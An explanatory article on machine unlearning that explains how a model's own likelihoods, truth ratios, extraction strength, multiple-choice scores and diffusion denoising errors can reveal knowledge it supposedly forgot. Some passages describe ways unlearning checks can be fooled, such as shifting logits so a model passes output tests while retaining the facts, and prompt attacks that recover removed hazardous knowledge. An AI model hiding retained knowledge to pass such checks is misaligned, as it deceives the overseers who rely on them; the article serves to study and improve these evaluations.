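# Using a generative model's own likelihoods to detect knowledge it supposedly forgot

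## What does it mean for a generative model to forget?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material, such as one person's private data, a copyrighted novel, a living painter's style or the steps for making a dangerous pathogen. The model has no separate record of this material for an engineer to delete, because training spreads what it learns from each text or picture across billions of numerical weights. Retraining the model from scratch without the material for every request would cost too much. Most methods therefore adjust the existing model, which leaves open whether the material is gone or the model has only stopped producing it.

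The usual way to check whether a generative model has forgotten something is to prompt it and examine its output. Another is to measure the probability the model assigns to the forbidden text or image, and the two checks can disagree.

In *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, to forget ten people, two per copy. One method they tested, WHP+, has a model write passages about unrelated people, replaces their names with the target's, and trains the copy on those passages. When asked for the birthplace of Benedetto Varchi, a sixteenth-century historian from Florence, a copy trained this way answered New York City. The researchers also tested the copies on multiple-choice questions about the ten people, with five options each. The copies answered 36.73% correctly on average, but the copy for one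 pair of people scored 71.79%. The original model scored 74.26%, and random guessing would give 20%.

Sun and colleagues think the model has not forgotten. In their view, WHP+ adds false connections alongside the true one, which survives and prevails when the question limits the possible answers. However, the five copies behind their averages varied widely. Two chose no better than chance, while the copy that scored 71.79% did better than the untreated model, which scored 48.72% on the same questions. Training meant to remove knowledge is unlikely to have added it, so something besides memory of the facts must affect these scores. Names can also hint at the answer. A model that had never read about Benedetto Varchi might still prefer Florence to Geneva because the name sounds Italian.

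### Generating and scoring

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

where $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Training feeds the network real text and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of each token that actually came next.

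A program generates text by drawing a token from these probabilities, appending it to the text and running the network again. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leak@k* that unlearning benchmarks rely almost exclusively on greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token every time. A program can also score a finished text by reading the probability that the network gives to each of its tokens, with the prompt and the tokens before it as context. The product of those probabilities is the conditional likelihood of the text given the prompt.

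Suppose a treated model, asked where Varchi was born, gives "New" a probability of 60%, "Florence" 5% and "Geneva" 0.01%. Greedy decoding will never produce Florence, and ten random samples will more likely than not miss it. The probabilities still show that the model rates Florence 500 times as likely as Geneva. Researchers have checked probabilities in this way since the early work on language-model unlearning. WHP+ derives from the method in *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023), which checked that the model no longer gave high probability to "magic" or "wizardry" after the words "Harry Potter studies".

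Diffusion models, the most common kind of image generator in this literature, learn a different task. Training takes a picture with its caption, mixes random noise into the picture and has the network predict which noise went in. The training loss, in the notation of Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

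Here $\epsilon$ is the true noise, $t$ is the step (a higher step means more noise), $z_t$ is the noised picture, $c$ is the caption and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction. The double bars give the squared distance between the predicted and true noise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures, steps and draws of noise. In Stable Diffusion, the open model that Gandikota and colleagues modify, $z_t$ is a compressed version of the picture, which saves computation.

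The program generates a picture by starting from pure noise, the seed, and repeatedly removing the noise it predicts. To score an existing picture, it adds known noise and measures how far its prediction is from that noise. A small denoising error under the caption "a church" suggests that the picture is likely under the model for that caption. The error stands in for a negative log-likelihood, but it is a rougher measure than the one available for text. A language model computes the exact probability of a text in one pass, while the error from one draw of noise at one step gives little information about a picture, so the tester has to average over many.

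### Data, capabilities and outputs

People want different things when they ask for a model to forget. Someone who invokes the right to erasure in European data-protection law wants to remove the influence of particular records. A laboratory worried about biological weapons wants to remove a capability, whichever texts it came from. A publisher may be satisfied if the model never reproduces its novel. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish two broad goals, removing the influence of training data and suppressing outputs, and argue that achieving one does not achieve the other. A model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman might still draw something close to him, because generative models generalise beyond their training examples.

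Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data filtered to remove explicit images took 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota and colleagues compared it with version 1.4 on a benchmark of 4,703 prompts. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, so retraining on filtered data only about halved the explicit output. Some of what remained may come from explicit pictures that the filter missed.

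Unlearning is formally defined as removing the influence of data from a model. Researchers also use the word for removing hazardous knowledge, where nobody can list all the sources, and for methods that only block an output. A survey, *SoK* (2025), therefore separates "suppression-intended" unlearning from methods that aim at removal. Concept erasure aims to remove a model's ability to depict a thing or a style. Gandikota and colleagues distinguish this goal from unlearning known training items because a model may have learned nudity or a painter's style from a large and unknown part of its data.

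Refusal training aims only to change a model's output, and an experiment in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it can leave knowledge behind. The researchers trained one variant of a model that takes both images and text to decline questions about invented people, leaving out the part of their method that lowers the probability of the answers. The variant scored 4.10 out of 5 for the quality of its refusals. When the researchers disallowed refusal and made it choose among four options, it picked the right one half the time, twice the rate of chance.

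A few methods recur in the literature. For language models, gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the unwanted texts less probable. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also lowers their probability, but its updates weaken as that probability falls relative to the original model's. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the network's internal activations on the unwanted texts towards a random direction. For image models, Gandikota and colleagues' Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) fine-tunes the network until its noise prediction for a concept's name steers away from the concept. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) recalculates the weights through which the prompt influences the image, in one step and without further training, so that the concept's name leads to something neutral.

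### The retrained reference

Every one of these methods needs a standard of success. The forget set is the collection of texts, facts or images that the model should lose, and the retain set is what it should keep. The natural standard is the model that would have existed if the forget set had never been in the training data. Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, write it as $A(D \setminus D_f)$, where $A$ is the training procedure, $D$ the full training data and $D_f$ the forget set. This is the retrained reference. If $U$ is the unlearning method, a strict criterion borrowed from the theory of privacy demands that, for every observable result $R$,

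$$P[A(D \setminus D_f) \in R] \le e^{\kappa}\, P[U(A(D), D, D_f) \in R] + \delta$$

and that the same hold with the two probabilities exchanged. With $\kappa$ and $\delta$ both at zero, no test of any kind can tell the unlearned model from a retrained one. A likelihood test examines one family of results $R$ among many. It can therefore show that a method has failed the criterion, and can never show on its own that a method has met it.

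The retrained reference also addresses the worry about Varchi's name, because it can guess whatever an ignorant model can guess. Reisizadeh and colleagues asked several models for the number of the bus route that would replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland, a fact from a news article in the forget set. Under greedy decoding, the retrained model produced a string of meaningless codes, but at least one of 64 random samples from the same model gave the correct number, 669. Since 669 is an easy guess after reading 666, a correct answer from an unlearned model would do little to prove that it had retained the fact.

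Even models that never learned a fact score it differently from one retraining to the next. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught small language models invented facts and built their retrained references several times from the same data. Numerical differences between the runs shifted the scores of individual facts. For nine facts in ten, the shift was at most 0.93 nats (units of natural-log probability), or a factor of about 2.5 in probability. In the least stable model family, the corresponding limit was 2.92 nats, a factor of more than 18. A smaller gap between an unlearned model and a single retrained reference may therefore be due only to variation between runs.

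Retraining a large commercial model even once without the data to be forgotten is too expensive, and it is unclear exactly which images to leave out to remove a concept like nudity. Much of the careful work therefore uses small models and invented facts, so that researchers control everything the model was trained on. TOFU, a widely used benchmark with 200 fictitious authors, compares the unlearned model with one trained only on the retain set, as *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) describes.

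As a working definition, a model holds residual knowledge about a forget set if some measurement on it distinguishes the forgotten content from comparable content it never learned, and does so better than the same measurement on the retrained reference. A single measurement can establish that the knowledge is there, but its absence is harder to establish because when one measurement fails, another might still detect it.

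### Two views of a score

On one view, a score reads the model more directly than a sample does, because the score is part of the model's distribution and a sample is only one draw from it. Work on pruning, which deletes weights to make a model smaller, shows that a model can answer wrongly while still ranking the right answer highly. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) examines questions that pruned models still got right as multiple choice but no longer answered correctly in free text. The first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 3.5 in a vocabulary of 151,936. Pruning has no forget set and isn't meant to cause forgetting, but greedy decoding would also miss a third-ranked answer after unlearning.

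Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, put this view to a cleaner test. He taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people, then used NPO to stop them producing some of the cities. He kept the lower layers frozen during this step, so the facts were still in the network by construction. The suppressed models answered correctly about as often as a model that had never been taught about these people. The log-probability of the true city did separate them, but in the opposite direction from what the Varchi case would suggest. In GPT-2 Small, the never-taught model gave the true city an average log-probability of −9.0 nats, and the two suppressed models gave it −46 and −28. Part of that drop was general damage, since NPO also lowered the scores of cities for people none of the models had been taught about. The rest was specific to the people whose cities were suppressed. A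 model with no information about a person would not systematically rank that person's true birthplace below other cities, so an abnormally low score can reveal that the model still holds the fact.

The opposing view is that a score is also only a behaviour. It comes from the same final layer as a sample, and it depends on which prompt and which string the tester chooses. Either choice can change the verdict. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports a model that unlearned material in English and then met TOFU's likelihood-based criterion in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi in Roman letters, but failed when the questions were in Hindi's own script.

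The choice of string matters as much. *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) describes models that unlearned a kind of step-by-step reasoning by gradient ascent. In the version that changed all the weights, the average log-probability per token of the worked solutions fell by 0.143, while that of the short final answers rose by 0.975. A tester would therefore report some forgetting after scoring the solutions, but the reverse after scoring the answers. The rise does not prove that the models still favoured the right answers, because the wrong ones may also have become more probable.

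Yang and Yeung took the objection furthest with a deliberate deception. They subtracted 10 from the logits of the forgotten answers, which hides the answers at the output but removes nothing from the network behind it. In 12 of 45 combinations of model and training run, the altered model passed all their output-based tests. Anyone who knew about the change could have undone it by adding the 10 back.

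## How is a language model's likelihood turned into a test of forgetting?

The conditional likelihood of an answer $a$ with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_T$, given a question $q$, follows from the chain rule of probability:

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$$

where $a_{<t}$ stands for the answer's tokens before position $t$. To read off these probabilities, the tester feeds the model the question followed by the complete forbidden answer. Products of many small numbers soon become too small for a computer to store accurately, so programs add logarithms:

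$$\log P(a \mid q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$$

This sum is the sequence log-probability. It is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the likelier the answer.

Take an invented answer of three tokens and three models: the original, a copy after unlearning, and a model that never learned the fact.

| Model | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Product | Log-probability (nats) |
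|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.684 | −0.38 |
| Unlearned | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.0126 | −4.37 |
| Never learned | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | −9.21 |

Greedy decoding will never produce this answer in either the unlearned model or the ignorant one, as long as some other token has a probability above 2% at the first position. A tester who scored only the first token would also find the two models identical. Yet the full answer is 126 times as likely in the unlearned model, because the second token is 14 times as likely and the third is 9 times as likely. Unlearning made the first token unlikely, but once that token is given, the model assigns the rest of the answer almost as high a probability as the original model does.

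### Supplying the answer's own words

The later tokens can reveal this only because the tester supplies the earlier ones, regardless of what the model would have written. This practice, called teacher forcing, is required by the chain rule and is also how models are trained. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) taught models about fictitious authors by lowering the average negative log-probability of the answer tokens, each given the question and the true tokens before it. Scoring an answer therefore measures the same quantity that training changed.

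The pattern in the invented example also occurs in real models. Reisizadeh and colleagues give an example where the sensitive answer began with the token "1". Once sampling had produced that token, the model assigned much higher probabilities to the tokens that followed, such as "3" and "years". *Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) similarly reports that, after unlearning with NPO, some models that take both images and text could still give the key words of a forgotten answer when the tester supplied the words before them.

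Supplied words can also make the next word easy to predict. A model never trained on text about an author will still give "Fiction" a high probability after "Historical". High probabilities late in an answer are therefore evidence of memory only if a model without that knowledge assigns lower ones, as in the table. Teacher forcing also doesn't show how likely the model is to produce those later words on its own.

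An answer can be no more likely than its least likely token. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) bases an unlearning method on the related observation that a model can reproduce a text exactly only if it gives the true next token a high probability at many positions. Lowering some of those probabilities is enough to make exact reproduction rare. That may be all that's needed to keep a novel from reappearing word for word, but it also shows that a small change can make a model's usual output look free of knowledge the model may still have.

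### Length and the words that carry the fact

If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of three tokens has a probability of 0.73 and an answer of thirty tokens has 0.04. The model is equally sure of each word in both. To compare answers of different lengths, Maini and colleagues take the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$P(a \mid q)^{1/|a|} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a|} \log p(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})\right)$$

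Here $|a|$ is the number of tokens. Perplexity, an older measure of how well a model predicts a text, is the reciprocal of the normalised probability. In the example, the normalised probabilities are 0.88 for the original model, 0.23 for the unlearned model and 0.05 for the ignorant one. Normalising reduces the ratio between the last two from 126 to 5, although the evidence is the same, because the ratio is now the average advantage per token.

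Normalising also makes the score less sensitive to the tokens that carry the fact. One answer in TOFU reads "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." The question already names her and asks about genre, so only the last two words add information. Suppose such an answer has twelve tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, and unlearning lowers the one that carries the fact to 0.01. The full answer becomes 90 times less likely, but its normalised probability falls only from 0.90 to 0.62.

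*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) separates the tokens that state facts from those that supply grammar. It defines a fact as forgotten when the probability of the true token falls to roughly the level of a guess among plausible names. The grammatical tokens should stay likely. This definition is closer to what most people mean by forgetting, but someone has to decide which tokens state the fact.

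An average over positions can mislead even when every token matters. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) tracked the probability of the true token at 7,211 positions in TOFU's forget set, using LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Before unlearning, the mean was 0.960. After four passes of one version of the training, it had dropped to 0.633, but 29.1% of the positions were still above 0.99. In a second version, the mean was 0.399 at the same stage, and only 1.2% of positions were still above 0.99.

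### Rank and extraction strength

Token rank records only the true token's position when the vocabulary is sorted from most to least likely, not the size of its probability. The blocked first token in the example has a probability of 0.02, so at most 48 tokens can be ahead of it. A rank of 49 or better is high in a vocabulary of 100,000, but it isn't evidence of memory here because the ignorant model gives the token the same probability.

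The most common score based on rank counts only first places. Exact memorisation is the share of positions at which the true token is the model's top choice, given the true tokens before it:

$$\mathrm{EM} = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a|} \mathbf{1}\left\{\arg\max_v\, p(v \mid q, a_{<t}) = a_t\right\}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is one when the condition holds and zero otherwise. The original model scores 3 out of 3 and the unlearned model 2 out of 3. The ignorant model scores 0 if other tokens rank first at every position. A token ranked second counts the same as one ranked last.

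Extraction strength asks how much of the answer the tester must reveal before the model can finish it. If $k$ is the smallest number of opening tokens after which greedy decoding reproduces the rest exactly, then

$$\mathrm{ES} = 1 - \frac{k}{|a|}$$

The original model needs no hint and scores 1. The unlearned model needs one of the answer's three tokens as a hint and scores 0.67, while the ignorant model never completes the answer and scores 0. Knowledge here means the ability to continue from a hint to the end of the answer without a mistake.

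That makes extraction strength depend on where the blocked token is. If the unlearned model's probabilities were 0.7, 0.9 and 0.02, the product would still be 0.0126 and exact memorisation would still be 2 out of 3, but extraction strength would drop to zero. The score is good at detecting a model that no longer starts its answers but can still complete them once given the start. It is zero for a model that reproduces everything except the last word, which is reasonable when that word is the fact and less so when it is filler.

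Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, recommended extraction strength after comparing five scores. They applied four unlearning methods to two language models and measured each score before and after several interventions, such as brief retraining and prompts designed to recover the unlearned material. They reasoned that a good score should keep the models in roughly the same order, so they looked for a strong linear correlation between the measurements before and after. Extraction strength was the most stable overall. ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the true answer's wording appears in the generated text, was the least stable after retraining. The comparison tested only stability, and a stable score can still measure something other than forgetting.

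*EvoMU* (2026) uses "extraction strength" for a different measure, the length-normalised likelihood of the true answer under prompts meant to draw it out. This measure is a probability and involves no hint, so the two kinds of extraction strength are not comparable.

### The truth ratio

When the probability of a true answer falls, the model may have lost the fact, or it may have become worse at writing sentences of that kind. Maini and colleagues distinguish these possibilities by comparing the true answer with false ones. They had GPT-4 write a paraphrase of each correct answer and five wrong answers in the same form. For Montenegro, the paraphrase gives her "primary literary genre" as Historical Fiction, and one wrong version gives Romance. They use a paraphrase because training on the original wording may have raised the probability of that exact sentence.

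With $\tilde{a}$ for the paraphrase and $\hat{a}_1, \dots, \hat{a}_5$ for the wrong answers, the truth ratio is

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat{a}_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}_i|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

A model that retains the fact should have a ratio well below one. A model that never learned it should have a ratio near one, though seldom exactly one, because some answers are more likely than others even without knowledge of the fact. Suppose the three-token answer were such a paraphrase, and the wrong answers had an average normalised probability of 0.05 in both models. The ratio would be 0.21 for the unlearned model and 1.08 for the model that never learned the fact.

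This measure treats knowledge as a preference for the truth over similar falsehoods. If unlearning makes every answer in that form ten times less likely per token, the ratio stays the same, so it cancels out some general damage. For the same reason, a tester can't use it to determine whether the model would ever produce the answer. A very high ratio is also suspicious, like the abnormally low scores of Kaleem's suppressed models. TOFU's final test therefore statistically compares the unlearned model's ratios with those of a retrained model.

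*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a shared software library for testing unlearning methods, reverses the measure so that a higher value indicates more knowledge. It divides the probability of the correct paraphrase by the sum of that probability and the probability of a wrong answer. A model that gives the two equal probability scores 0.5. With the numbers above, the unlearned model would score 0.82 and the ignorant one 0.48. Readers need to know which formula produced a "truth ratio" of 0.2 before they can tell whether the model has forgotten.

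### Forced choice

The most familiar test in work on dangerous knowledge also compares right answers with wrong ones, but it usually scores the letters that label the answers instead of their text. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced thousands of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, as a stand-in for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. The prompt shows a question and four options labelled A to D, and whichever of the four letters has the highest logit counts as the model's answer. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

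Li and colleagues used the test on their own method, which pushes the network's activations on hazardous text towards those of a novice. The method cut the biosecurity score of Zephyr-7B, an open model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by only 1.5 percentage points. They argue that a model with a low biosecurity score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that one with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

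A low score is weaker evidence of forgetting than a high score is of retained knowledge, because unlearning can break the format of the answer. Before unlearning, a model that has just read four options and the word "Answer:" will normally put most of its probability on the four letters. Afterwards it might put 99.9% on some meaningless token and 0.1% on the letters. The scoring program still picks the most probable of the four letters. If that is always C, accuracy will be about 25% even if the network still encodes every answer.

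*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) reports that Zephyr-7B treated with RMU had a forced-choice accuracy of 30.2% on the biosecurity questions. Accuracy was 38.9% when the model's top token was one of the four letters and 25.2%, which is chance, when it was anything else. This implies that the model kept to the format on only about 37% of the questions. The split in accuracy fits two explanations. The broken format may be hiding knowledge on the other questions, or RMU, which scrambles the activations on hazardous text, may have disrupted the format most on the questions where it also did the most damage to the knowledge.

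*Position* (2024) demonstrates this more cleanly with harmless MMLU questions, which the model was never supposed to forget. It replaced one wrong option in each question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that is frequent in the texts used for unlearning. Across MMLU, the accuracy of a model treated with RMU fell by 28%, while that of the untreated model generally rose. Since the swap didn't change the knowledge needed to answer the questions, a single phrase in the prompt can make a forced-choice score fall sharply.

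One alternative is to drop the letters and score the text of each option. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, compare the two rules:

$$\hat{\ell} = \arg\max_{\ell \in \{A,B,C,D\}} p(\ell \mid q, \text{options}) \qquad\qquad \hat{a} = \arg\max_{a \in \{a_1,\dots,a_4\}} \frac{1}{|a|}\log P(a \mid q)$$

Under the second rule, the model sees only the question, and the tester picks the option with the highest average log-probability per token. This rule needs no answer format, but the wording of the options affects the result. When Feng and colleagues gave unlearned models further training meant to restore the knowledge, accuracy returned to its original level under the letter rule but not under the text rule, especially for models treated with NPO. Perhaps the training mainly repaired the models' ability to pick a letter,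 or perhaps the text rule is poor at detecting knowledge that the letter rule can detect.

They also searched for short additions to the prompt that would make the same models produce the right answer, and counted how often they succeeded under three criteria. When the correct letter only had to be more likely than the other three, RMU and NPO both lowered the success rate slightly. When it had to be more likely than every other token in the vocabulary, both lowered the rate a great deal. When the model had to write the answer out, RMU still lowered the rate on the biosecurity and cybersecurity questions, but NPO tended to raise it above that of the untreated model. The large drop under the second criterion is consistent with a broken answer format, since the letters can keep their order while other tokens become more likely than all of them.

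How much a model appears to have forgotten depends on the type of question. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) found higher error rates after unlearning on true-or-false questions than on multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank ones, so a tester who used only true-or-false questions would have concluded that the models had forgotten more.

Even with the format intact, 25% may be the wrong target. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether any long word from each correct WMDP answer appeared in the texts that models are supposed to unlearn. It found a match for 46.1% of the cybersecurity answers and 92.9% of the biosecurity answers, though many of the matches were coincidences. Matching words is a crude test, but it suggests that a model could lose everything it learned from the cybersecurity texts and still answer many of the questions using other training data.

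### Which scores researchers use in 2026

Researchers still regularly use the scores from 2024. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) includes normalised probability, exact memorisation, extraction strength and the truth ratio among its measures. *EvoMU* reports probability and its own version of extraction strength on TOFU. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still measures forgetting by multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP, and Zephyr-7B is one of its two models. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) also treats lower WMDP accuracy as stronger unlearning. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) use the letter rule too in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, but they interpret a low score only as suppression of the answer.

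Dorna and colleagues tested how well such scores distinguish knowledge from ignorance. They trained 30 models on facts from TOFU's forget set, in varied wordings, and 30 on similar material without those facts. Faithfulness is the chance that a randomly chosen model from the first group scores above one from the second, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. To test robustness, they took models that counted as unlearned under a score and checked whether they still did after compressing the weights to four bits. Separately, they retrained the models on the forget set to see whether the score recovered faster than in a model that had never learned it.

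| Score | Faithfulness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Normalised probability | 0.82 | 0.65 |

The truth ratio was the best of the four at separating the two groups, and extraction strength had the best overall balance. The test used only versions of one small language model, Llama-3.2 1B, and one set of invented facts.

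The ranking changed when *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) ran a similar comparison of 13 scores on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images and text. The truth ratio was the most robust score, but it separated models with the knowledge from models without it less well than plain probability did. Classification questions were also robust but separated the two groups poorly. BLEU did best overall. It compares the wording of a generated answer with that of the true answer and doesn't use probabilities.

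## How is an image model's denoising error turned into a test of forgetting?

Unlike a language model, a diffusion model has no list of token probabilities to multiply. It arrives at a picture through a long chain of denoising steps, and many different chains end in the same picture. If $z_0$ is the finished picture, $z_T$ the seed, and $z_1$ to $z_{T-1}$ the partly noised pictures between them, the likelihood of the picture under a condition $c$ is

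$$p_\theta(z_0 \mid c) = \int p(z_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t, c)\; dz_{1:T}$$

Here $p(z_T)$ is the probability density of the seed, and each factor in the product is the density of one denoising step. The integral adds up the densities of all the chains that could have produced the picture. Stable Diffusion stores a 512 by 512 pixel picture as 16,384 numbers, so with a thousand steps the integral runs over about 16 million variables, and no computer can evaluate it directly.

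The usual way round this is to start from the real picture, add noise to it, and consider only the chains that this noising produces. With $q$ for the noising process, which is fixed and fully known, the result is a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

$$\log p_\theta(z_0 \mid c) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(z_{0:T}\mid c)}{q(z_{1:T}\mid z_0)}\right]$$

A high value on the right-hand side means that the picture is likely, but a low value doesn't rule that out, because the true likelihood may be far higher. The gap between the bound and the true likelihood depends on how much the noising chains differ from the chains by which the model would generate the picture. Ordinary training reduces that difference. Erasure may increase it again, in which case the bound would fall further than the likelihood itself.

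Each denoising step is a bell curve centred on the network's guess, and the logarithm of a bell curve is a squared distance. The bound therefore reduces to a sum of denoising errors:

$$\log p_\theta(z_0\mid c)\;\ge\; C - \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[\sum_{t=2}^{T} w_t\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\rVert^2 - \log p_\theta(z_0\mid z_1,c)\right]$$

$C$ doesn't depend on the condition, and the weights $w_t$ follow from how much noise each step adds. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, dropped the last term, which is usually small, and weighted every step equally. This leaves the negative of the average denoising error. It is no longer strictly a bound, but it worked better on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A diffusion model classified 77.5% of the pictures correctly with equal weights,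 compared with 71.6% with the theoretical weights.

### The diffusion classifier

The method of Li and colleagues takes a picture and a list of candidate prompts, such as the names of dog breeds. For each draw of a timestep and noise, it measures the denoising error once under every prompt, and it averages the errors over many draws. Whichever prompt has the lowest average error, $\bar{E}_i$ for prompt $c_i$, is the answer. If all the prompts are equally probable beforehand, Bayes' theorem converts the errors into a posterior, the probability of each prompt given the picture:

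$$p(c_i \mid z_0) = \frac{\exp(-\bar{E}_i)}{\sum_j \exp(-\bar{E}_j)}, \qquad \bar{E}_i = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_i,t)\rVert^2$$

The scale of the exponent is arbitrary because the method drops the weights and averages the errors instead of summing them. The ranking of the prompts is still informative, but a posterior of 99% shouldn't be read as 99% certainty.

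Clark and Jaini (2023) published the same idea at the same time in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* and tried it on Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen.

Every prompt has to face the same noise at the same timesteps. Some draws of noise are much harder to predict than others, whatever the prompt, and this variation swamps the small difference that the prompt makes. Suppose three draws give these errors for a photograph of a Great Pyrenees, a large white dog that looks much like a Samoyed (the figures are invented):

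| Draw | Error under "Samoyed" | Error under "Great Pyrenees" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 127 | 3 |
| 2 | 88 | 86 | 2 |
| 3 | 171 | 167 | 4 |

The correct breed has the lower error on every draw. But a tester who scored "Samoyed" on the first two draws and "Great Pyrenees" on the last two would get average errors of 109 and 126.5 and choose the wrong breed. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in real errors for these two breeds. The errors varied widely between noise draws, while the difference between the prompts was much steadier. Without pairing, even thousands of draws could not separate the categories reliably.

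*LoReUn* (2025) points out that the denoising error has a different scale at different timesteps, so two pictures scored at different timesteps are not comparable. A test of forgetting should therefore use the same timesteps when it compares pictures with one another or an erased model with the original.

The choice of timesteps also matters. With only one timestep per category, accuracy on photographs of pets was highest around step 500 of 1,000. The prompt adds little when there is so little noise that most of the picture is still visible, and hardly anything is left to match with the prompt when there is a lot of noise. When Li and colleagues used more draws, spreading them evenly over the whole range worked better than concentrating them in the middle.

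Classifying one picture from the pets dataset, which has 37 breeds, required 25 runs of the network for each breed, then another 225 for each of the best five. Those 2,050 runs took 18 seconds on a single RTX 3090 graphics card. A picture from ImageNet took about 1,000 seconds. A test of forgetting is faster because it needs only a few prompts. At the speed of the pets test, 250 draws under each of four conditions would take about nine seconds per picture.

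Li and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.0 and reported the following percentage accuracies. CLIP is an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions, and OpenCLIP is an open counterpart.

| Dataset | Diffusion classifier | Classifier trained on Stable Diffusion's own pictures | CLIP ResNet-50 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 87.3 | 31.3 | 85.4 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures, ten categories) | 88.5 | 35.3 | 75.6 | 97.3 |
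| ImageNet | 61.4 | 18.9 | 58.2 | 76.8 |
| Aircraft | 26.4 | 9.4 | 19.3 | 42.3 |

The second and third columns both draw on Stable Diffusion's knowledge of these categories, one through its errors and the other through its generated pictures. Using the errors gave far better results. Li and colleagues suspect that a classifier trained on generated pictures learns features that don't carry over to real photographs, so the difference doesn't measure how much knowledge sampling misses. It does show that a model's errors can be used to recognise things that a classifier fails to learn from its pictures.

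The table also shows that the unmodified model misclassifies nearly 40% of the ImageNet images and almost three quarters of the aircraft images. This limits the method, because an erased model's failure to recognise a picture is evidence of forgetting only if the unmodified model recognised it.

Later work has mostly used the classifier as a tool. *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Zero-Shot Generative Classification* (2024) still described this use of generative models as underexplored. In *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Beerens, Richardson and colleagues (2025) used it to classify pictures generated by erased models, and found that ten draws per prompt were accurate enough to sort them among about fifty artists or objects. They ran the classifier on an ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion 2.1, not on the erased models.

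### What the prompt adds

A crowded street scene is harder to denoise than a plain wall under any prompt. To separate the effect of the prompt from the difficulty of the picture, a tester can run the same draws again under the null condition, the empty prompt, and subtract:

$$G(z_0,c) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\Big[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)\rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\rVert^2\Big]$$

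Up to scale, and if the bound falls short by about the same amount under both conditions, this gap estimates

$$\log p(z_0\mid c)-\log p(z_0) = \log\frac{p(c\mid z_0)}{p(c)}$$

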